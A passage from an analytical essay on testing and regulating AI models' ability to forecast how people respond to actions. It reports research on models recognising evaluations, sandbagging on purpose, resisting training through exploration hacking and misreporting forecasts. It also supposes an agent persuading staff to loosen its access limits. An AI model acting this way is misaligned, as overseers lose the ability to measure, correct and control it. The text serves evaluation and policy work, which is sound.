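Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which is hard to check if they might be hiding things. Li and colleagues also report earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, in up to a third of Apollo Research's runs that involved scheming, and that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

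A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this internal signal grew predictably with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. These results don't show that the models act on what they recognise.

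A model could easily recognise the desk test, because few clients ask for three probabilities before an agent sells something for them. An evaluator could make the test look more natural by having the client ask for the forecasts to help choose an opening price.

### Trying to detect sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest to see whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two to underperform. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activations. That team classified only one of the five correctly.

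The testers suspected all three innocent models, and the one model they were confident about deploying was one of the two that underperformed. They also put a 95% probability on sandbagging by a model that was essentially a copy of the weak but trustworthy model they were using for comparison. They had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. (The rules of the contest rewarded confident answers, so they may have exaggerated the 95%.)

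The contest was small, and the team that prepared the models had directly trained them to underperform. A model that decided to sandbag through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder, because it could adapt to the testers. Still, the result suggests that evaluators should design tests that work even if they can't tell which models are holding back.

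### Having another system carry out the action

One safeguard is to choose the action at random and have a separate program carry it out. If a program did all the bargaining in the desk test, the agent could not make an accurate forecast turn out wrong.

The model could still misreport its forecasts, and the test would no longer cover what it knows about its own bargaining. To include that, an evaluator could let the model carry out half of the sales. If its forecasts were much worse for those sales, it might be acting to make them wrong, or it might not know how it bargains. No published sandbagging experiment seems to have used this safeguard, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the design.

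### Comparing forecasts with choices

A model that misreports its forecasts may still act on what it knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it to make a decision about the same patient. They then check whether the decision helps predict the true diagnosis better than the stated probability does alone.

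Suppose a model estimates that each of 200 patients has a 30% chance of having a disease, and treats 100 of them. If 45% of the treated patients and 15% of the others have the disease, rather than 30% of each group, the model's choices contain information that its forecasts left out. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs the harms and benefits of treatment. Yamin and colleagues found gaps between models' choices and forecasts in four medical settings, though the gaps were small for the strongest models. Nobody had asked these models to hide anything, so a small gap is normal.

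Now suppose an agent says that offers A and B each have a 60% chance of acceptance, and either would be worth 100 to its client. Over 100 trials, it chooses A 95 times. If it were picking at random, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10²¹ sets of trials. Something makes the agent favour A, but there are several innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
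| It usually picks the first offer on the list | Reverse the order |
| It rounds 64% and 56% to 60% | Ask for exact figures |
| It prefers A for another reason, such as politer wording | Use the same wording for both |
| Its stated forecasts vary a lot from one attempt to the next | Ask several times and average |

The last check can use the procedure in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which is to ask for each probability five times, with a prompt that doesn't mention any actions or payoffs, and average the answers.

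The 95 choices also don't show how much better the agent thinks A is. In a common model of noisy choice, the odds of choosing A are e^(βd), where d is the difference in value between the offers and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better one. Odds of 95 to 5 mean βd = ln 19, or about 2.94. Out of the 100 points that a deal is worth, d is then about 3 if β is 1 and about 29 if β is 0.1.

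To measure the difference, the evaluator can gradually lower the value of A. If the agent starts choosing B once A is worth less than 80, it is acting as if

80 × P(A) = 100 × P(B)

so A is 1.25 times as likely to succeed as B. If it really gives B a 60% chance, it must give A 75%. The evaluator can then pick offers at random and see what happens. If A succeeds 75% of the time and B 60%, the agent's choices reflect knowledge that its forecasts left out. If both succeed 60% of the time, the agent merely has a mistaken preference for A.

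Even the first result wouldn't prove that the agent was hiding anything, because a model can choose well without being able to express what it knows in numbers. But a large gap would be more surprising in a strong model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. They could predict the most capable models' answers well by assuming a single underlying belief about each case. Weaker models were much more likely to give inconsistent answers.

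A comparison of forecasts and choices can't detect foresight that shows up in neither.

### Checking whether forecasts are coherent

A model that makes up some of its forecasts may contradict its other forecasts about related events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests for such contradictions by asking for the probability of one event, the probability of a second event if the first happens, and the probability of both, which should equal the product of the other two.

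Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that a buyer will reply, a 50% chance of a deal if he does, and a 20% chance that he will reply and agree to a deal. The last figure should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If these were market prices for contracts that pay $1, a trader could make $0.20 whatever happened. The trader would buy the contract on both events for $0.20, sell the conditional contract for $0.50 (refunding the $0.50 if there is no reply), and sell half a contract on a reply for $0.40.

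However, incoherence is weak evidence of hiding. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) used stock market data to measure incoherence by this kind of guaranteed profit, and found that it was common and often sizable. It was worse when the forecasts had more complicated logical relationships. Coherence doesn't show that forecasts are honest either, because false forecasts can be consistent with each other.

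### Further training

In the second phase of the contest, Taylor and colleagues gave the testers another 80 person-hours and allowed them to train the models. The testers then classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored full performance on that test in both underperforming models. The testers ran out of time to try this on one of them, so the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. Training on examples from other tests restored performance less reliably.

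Training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding any ability too. One of them gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the testers wrongly continued to suspect it. The size of an improvement also doesn't reliably show how much ability a model was hiding. One model gained about 35 points on a test where it had been hiding only 13. Further training is therefore better at bringing out hidden ability than at showing that a model was hiding it.

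*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) objects that this kind of training needs correct examples, which people can't supply for abilities beyond their own. Forecasting is partly an exception. An evaluator can run an action 1,000 times in a simulation, find that it leads to a deal 62% of the time, and use 62% as the correct answer, even if no human could have predicted it. But nobody can produce such an example for how a particular minister would react to a threat.

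Training that rewards a model's own successful attempts may be less dependable at bringing out hidden abilities than training on worked examples. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted the reward-based training, but training on worked examples quickly brought those abilities back.

### Rewarding success

An evaluator can also give the agent a task in which foresight helps it succeed, and judge it by the results. Suppose an agent forecasts a 55% chance of a deal at every opening price, but consistently sells desks for $40 more than other agents get from similar buyers. The agent may be able to predict buyers much better than its forecasts suggest, or it may just have learned a good routine. Changing the buyers so that the routine fails would help to distinguish these explanations.

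This safeguard works only if the model prefers the reward to whatever it would gain by looking weak. Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. Useful work outside a test may provide a stronger incentive, because a model that looks weak in order to be deployed is unlikely to stay in use if it does its job badly. But ordinary work wouldn't reveal how well the model can forecast responses to blackmail.

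### What a low score can show

A score well below chance can be evidence of ability. Suppose a model has to say which of two actions will work better in 100 cases. A model that is guessing should get about 50 right, and would get 35 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. A model that scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from tests that psychologists use to detect exaggerated symptoms. In a pilot, researchers told small models to underperform, but none of the 12 conditions produced scores significantly below chance, so a score near 50 doesn't rule out sandbagging.

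For most low scores, the conclusion depends on how likely a capable model is to hide its ability. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model has strong foresight. Models without it score low 95% of the time, those with it score low 10% of the time if they try their best, and those that hide it always score low. After a low score, the chance that the model has strong foresight is:

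| Share of capable models that would hide it | Chance after a low score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 20.8% |

Nobody knows which row applies to current models. If every capable model would hide its foresight, a low score would be no evidence that a model lacks it.

Low scores can also result from a poor test. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software vulnerabilities. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. They conclude that evaluations can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

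A low score can support a limited conclusion about misuse. If evaluators have trained the model, given it good tools and still failed to find strong foresight, users with less skill and access probably won't get it from the model either. This no longer holds if someone steals the model's weights or its developer publishes them, since others could then do everything the evaluators did.

A low score is much weaker evidence about a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers who rely on low scores should have to state and defend their assumptions, including that their tests brought out the model's full ability. For autonomous systems, they consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify that assumption.

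## Does ordinary decision support already need this kind of forecasting?

A high score on a test of action-conditional forecasts would be hard to interpret because ordinary decisions depend on the same skill. A doctor choosing between two drugs wants to know how likely the patient is to recover on each. A shop considering a price increase has to estimate how many customers it would lose, and a government considering a ban on phones in schools wants to know how the ban would affect exam results.

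Choosing which experiment to run also requires forecasts of this kind. Suppose an education ministry will adopt a tutoring programme if it raises test scores by at least 0.1 standard deviations, and can afford to test either a reading programme or a maths programme. It expects the reading programme to raise scores by 0.3, with an 80% chance that the gain is between 0.2 and 0.4. For the maths programme it expects a gain of 0.1, with an 80% chance that it is between −0.1 and 0.3. A trial of the reading programme would probably confirm that it is worth adopting, whereas a trial of the maths programme could easily change whether the ministry adopts it. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, note that such forecasts already affect which treatments a research lab invests in.

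*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI, describes a tool that would make these forecasts much easier to produce. With "scenario planning on tap", a user would describe a situation and a proposed action. Language models would then play the main people and organisations, and another model, the "game master", would judge what their decisions lead to. The system would run the scenario hundreds of times and report how often each outcome occurred. It could also search for points where a small change would greatly affect the outcome, and someone planning to manipulate a parliament would want to find those points. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, and admits that the forecasts would be hard to check, since a scenario about 2030 can't be scored until that year.

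AI regulators might also need action-conditional forecasts. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a regulator or an outside agency run several forecasting models with read-only access to each AI company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters if the company carried on as planned. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without extra biosecurity safeguards. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

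A forecast conditional on release could repeat the mistake in the apology files. If companies release only the models they have found to be safe, a release is evidence of safety, and the forecast may understate the risk of releasing an untested model. Inside access reduces this problem, because a forecaster who has seen the company's safety results learns little from its decision to release. Abaluck adds that regulators would ideally also know how much each response would lower the risk. If the chance of a disaster is 2.0% with the release and 1.9% without it, blocking the release barely lowers the risk.

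### Forecasts of published experiments

Models are already fairly good at some of these forecasts. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. It covered 70 survey experiments in the United States with almost 120,000 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and had it predict their answers. They then compared its predictions under different messages to forecast each effect. These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

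To check whether GPT-4 had memorised results, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended, and the correlation stayed high.

GPT-4 estimated the effects to be about twice as large as they were. Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German news report on the study. The exaggeration matters less for choosing between messages than for deciding whether to send one at all. If two messages would raise vaccination rates by 1 and 2 points and the forecasts are 2 and 4, a health ministry will still pick the better message. But if a campaign is worth its cost only when it achieves 3 points, the ministry will wrongly go ahead. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on a separate set of 15 large studies that included field experiments, taz reports, though experts' pooled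 forecasts were no better.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models forecast the effects of economic interventions. The models read researchers' plans for 36 studies and forecast 1,459 effects. The studies covered many ordinary decisions, such as whether to ban phones in schools, restrict the use of food benefits to buy sugary drinks, or pay people to take their HIV medication. For one question, the models forecast how certain pricing schemes would change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something.

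The table gives the mean squared errors on 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026, with effects in standard deviations:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the studies themselves. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract this, Astra's error was 62% lower. Five of the six models in the study also estimated their own uncertainty well. Their ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time.

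The study does not directly compare the models with human forecasters. Vivalt instead compares them with forecasts made by averaging earlier studies of the same kind of development programme. Those forecasts had a much larger error, 0.095, but they were for a different set of studies with larger effects. Adjusting for effect size reduced the error to 0.035, and the difference from Astra's error was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

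Vivalt's checks for memorised results are unusually thorough. She kept only papers whose first known public results came after each model's training cutoff, and excluded any with results in earlier seminar abstracts, slides or news reports. She gave the models no web access and required them to flag any result they remembered. They flagged results from some of the excluded papers but from none of those she kept. She also removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to about half of the sample, in case those results had leaked. On the remaining papers, the models' forecasts were still more accurate than predicting the average effect.

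Some of the research plans contained results from small pilot studies, which might have made forecasting easy. Excluding the papers with those plans leaves 251 of the 862 questions, and Astra's error on these is still about half the error from predicting no effect.

In *CivWorldBench*, by contrast, most models forecast the effects of interventions less accurately than if they had predicted no effect. One possible reason is that economists have studied many similar policies and write detailed plans, while nobody has written much about secretly changing a rival's personality in Freeciv. Vivalt did find that forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer. If that is the reason, models may be much better at forecasting the effects of a school phone ban than those of an unusual plot against a minister.

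These forecasts are also mostly about average effects on large groups. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades younger people but annoys older ones. This weakness matters less for a national campaign than for someone trying to influence one official.

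### The same forecasts for opposite purposes

Suppose a model forecasts how three social media posts would change the share of people who intend to get vaccinated:

| Post | Forecast change |
|---|---|
| A nurse's story | +4 points |
| Official statistics | +1 point |
| A rumour about side effects | −6 points |

A health ministry that wants more people vaccinated could use the same forecasts as someone who wants to stop the vaccination campaign. The ministry would publish the nurse's story, and the opponent would spread the rumour. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this danger by having GPT-4 pick out posts likely to reduce people's intentions to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

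He suggests safeguards against using AI to write harmful messages or to rank them. But the ministry has a good reason to ask for the same ranking, because it needs to know which rumour to rebut first. The question "What will happen if people see this post?" doesn't show who is asking or why.

### Possible dividing lines

Other features of a forecast might separate ordinary planning from dangerous strategy. The table tries five, with examples chosen for illustration. In each row, a rule that restricted forecasts with the feature would catch the ordinary use and miss the harmful one:

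| Feature | Ordinary use with the feature | Harmful use without it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is about the model's own action | A clinic's AI assistant predicts which reminder will get a patient to attend | A blackmailer asks how an official would react to his letter |
| The people affected object or resist | A vaccination campaign addresses people who distrust vaccines | A fraudster asks how trusting customers would respond to a fake investment |
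| The forecast looks several steps ahead | A mediator plans three rounds of talks | A hacker asks which single email will get an employee's password |
| The model also carries out the action | An agent sells its client's desk | A model ranks rumours for someone who posts them himself |
| The model adapts to opponents | A firm sets its prices against rivals | A scammer sends everybody the same message |

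The easiest feature to disguise would be whose action is being forecast. A user can replace "if you send this letter" with "if a company sends this letter" and get nearly the same forecast, and an agent could ask another model the same question.

A rule based on whether people resist a plan would cover many legitimate policies, although resistance may seem closer to what makes strategy dangerous. Pupils may try to get around a phone ban, and tax cheats resist tax inspectors. The rule would also miss frauds, because victims usually don't resist until they understand what is happening. Asking instead whether people would object if they knew everything about the plan would catch frauds, but it would still catch tax inspections, since a tax cheat who knew about one in advance would object even more.

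Counting how many steps ahead a system can forecast doesn't help much either in separating dangerous forecasting from ordinary decision support. A mediator has to predict how each side will react to a proposal, what it will offer in return, and whether the other side will accept. If she can't look that far ahead, she may propose something reasonable too early and see both sides reject it. A doctor choosing a drug has to consider which treatments will remain if it fails. Yet some harmful actions, such as leaking a document, take only one step.

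Adapting to opponents is essential in ordinary business. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 items a month at a profit of $4 each and considers lowering its price by $1. If its rivals do nothing, it will sell 1,500 items and its monthly profit will rise from $4,000 to $4,500. If they match the cut, it will sell 1,100 and earn only $3,300. With a 70% chance that they match it, the expected profit is

0.7 × $3,300 + 0.3 × $4,500 = $3,660

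The firm should therefore keep its price. A model that couldn't forecast the rivals' reaction would recommend a cut that loses money on average. The forecast does harm customers, though, since they would have preferred the lower price.

Whether the model also acts is the most useful of the five features because it affects who can stop a bad plan. If a person has to send the letter, they can refuse. But this feature is more useful for deciding how much supervision an agent needs than for identifying which forecasts are dangerous.

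Requiring all five features together doesn't solve the problem. An AI agent that negotiates a tenant's rent over several rounds has them all: it forecasts its own actions, faces a landlord who resists, plans ahead, sends the messages and adapts to the replies. It differs from a blackmailer's agent because it makes honest offers rather than threats and has a legitimate goal. A forecasting score can't reveal these differences, because they are in the actions and goals that somebody gives the forecaster.

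### Where to set a threshold

Even if nothing in a forecasting question shows that the use is dangerous, a regulator could require extra precautions for any model above some level of skill. The regulator could set an absolute threshold for how well the model forecasts the consequences of its own actions, measure how much better these forecasts are than its passive ones, or test only forecasts about people who resist.

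In this invented example, skill is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that a model removes. The three thresholds are 30% for own-action skill, a gap of 20 points between own-action and passive skill, and 30% for skill against people who resist:

| Model | Passive | Own-action | Against resistance | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News forecaster | 50% | 10% | 5% | None |
| Shop's sales agent | 10% | 40% | 5% | Absolute, gap |
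| Mediator's assistant | 30% | 40% | 35% | Absolute, resistance |
| Fraudster's agent | 25% | 35% | 10% | Absolute |
| Leading general model | 55% | 50% | 45% | Absolute, resistance |

The absolute threshold covers the fraudster's agent and the general model, but also the shop and the mediator. It would probably cover most capable models. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1's error was 25% lower than the error from predicting no effect, and the five newer models' errors were at least 41% lower. If a regulator set the threshold at a 30% reduction in error for action-conditional forecasts on questions like hers, it would cover all five newer models because they are good at forecasting the effects of policies and prices.

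Human performance doesn't provide an obvious cutoff. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 human forecasts for 100 social science projects. They found that people overestimated effects on average, that expertise in the field didn't make forecasters more accurate, and that more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A model could therefore beat many experts without being exceptionally good.

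Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, offer a more meaningful unit for an absolute threshold. Their "equivalent sample size" is the amount of data a conventional statistical method would need to predict as well as the language model:

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(model)

where e(N) is the method's average error after training on N cases. The language models they tested were worth about 20 cases for predicting people's wages and about 600 for predicting whether people owned their homes. They also extend the measure to the effects of treatments.

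This unit suits the danger well because someone who wants to blackmail a minister can't first practise on 600 comparable ministers. A model whose forecasts were worth 600 attempts would make up for that missing practice. But a regulator would need data from real blackmail attempts to measure a model's forecasts this way. The result also depends on the statistical method used for comparison, so developers and regulators would have to agree on one.

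The gap threshold has the worst results in the table. It flags the shop's agent, which is good at one narrow task, and misses the general model because that model is good at everything. The developer of the shop's agent could also get it below the threshold by improving its passive forecasts, without changing how it sells. The gap is also harder to measure than either score. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points.

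Koyun makes better use of a gap by comparing forecasts made with the treatment hidden and with it shown. An evaluator could adopt that design to avoid flagging a model that can only identify easy disputes. But the model whose forecasts improve most when the treatment is shown may be the most useful to doctors, so the comparison measures skill rather than danger.

A threshold based on predicting people who resist comes closest to testing for strategy. It excludes the shop's agent and covers the general model. It also covers the mediator, and probably tools for tax inspectors or for police who negotiate with kidnappers. It misses the fraudster's agent, which only needs to predict trusting people.

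There is also very little data for choosing its level. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) reviews 113 works, 54 of which take the system's own action into account. Only two directly tested forecasts of how people would respond to an action the researchers had assigned. The nine studies that assigned actions and recorded people's responses involved robots or tutoring systems, not language models. The review may have missed others, since both direct tests turned up only in a later, targeted search. Simulated opponents could supply more data, but only if they resist the way people do.

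Abaluck would base the trigger on the forecast probability of harm rather than on demonstrated capabilities, which he thinks may be a poor guide to danger. One advantage is that the same model can fall on different sides of the threshold depending on how it is released. The risk might be 0.2% if a company runs the model on its own servers and monitors its use, and 3% if anyone can download it. Abaluck doesn't set the threshold, but he says that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Disasters are too rare to show whether such forecasts are accurate. He would therefore test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as smaller security incidents, although a forecaster who does well on those could still be badly wrong about disasters.

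### Limits on ability and limits on deployment

A limit on ability would stop a developer from training or releasing a model that forecasts the effects of actions too well. It would protect against harm by users and by the model itself, and wouldn't depend on recognising harmful requests. But it would also keep the ministry, the mediator and the firm from using such a model. The same goes for Abaluck's regulator and LawZero's guardrail, which both need good forecasts of what an AI system will cause.

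Such a limit would also be hard to maintain. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 openly available experiments. The training improved the models' predictions for studies that weren't in the training data, and the best model had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. So after a company releases a model that passes the test, someone else could improve it with public data. But the training data came from ordinary experiments, so this doesn't show that the same method would work for forecasts of blackmail.

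Limits on deployment restrict what people and agents can do with the forecasts. A company could refuse to rank ways of threatening someone, investigate accounts that test thousands of messages on a simulated official, and require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. These rules can depend on the action and sometimes on its purpose, so they would not affect the mediator unless she asked about threats.

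Filters work poorly when the request looks innocent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for forecasts has a harmful purpose, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 101 of every 10,000 requests, of which fewer than one, on average, is harmful. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many ordinary users, so the company running the filter would need a cheap second check. The filter would also miss someone who asks which vaccination message works best, sees the whole ranking and uses the worst one.

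Restricting the forecasts to large companies and governments creates a different risk, because the members of parliament whom the business owner wants to manipulate might have no way to anticipate his plan. Rules about particular actions, such as threats and fraud, avoid this problem better than rules about who may request forecasts. Forethought worries that people could use these tools to plan schemes that benefit them at others' expense, and that those who can afford the best foresight could outmanoeuvre everyone else. It therefore thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. It also expects them to be beneficial overall, but says that judgement is worth revisiting.

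Limits on deployment look better than limits on ability for preventing misuse of a model that stays on its developer's servers. They preserve more ordinary uses, and the developer can tighten them when it discovers a new kind of abuse. They are much less effective once anyone can download the model, because users can remove the filters and run their own search. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would have to decide whether its forecasts are acceptable for anyone to have, and a measure of ability is more relevant to that decision.

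The same is true of an agent that might pursue its own aims. Its developer can limit its access to money, email and other systems, but an agent that forecasts people well might persuade an employee to loosen those limits. A high score could be a reason to require two people's approval for its actions, or to keep it away from the staff who control its access. With either restriction, a person could still use its forecasts to plan a vaccination campaign.
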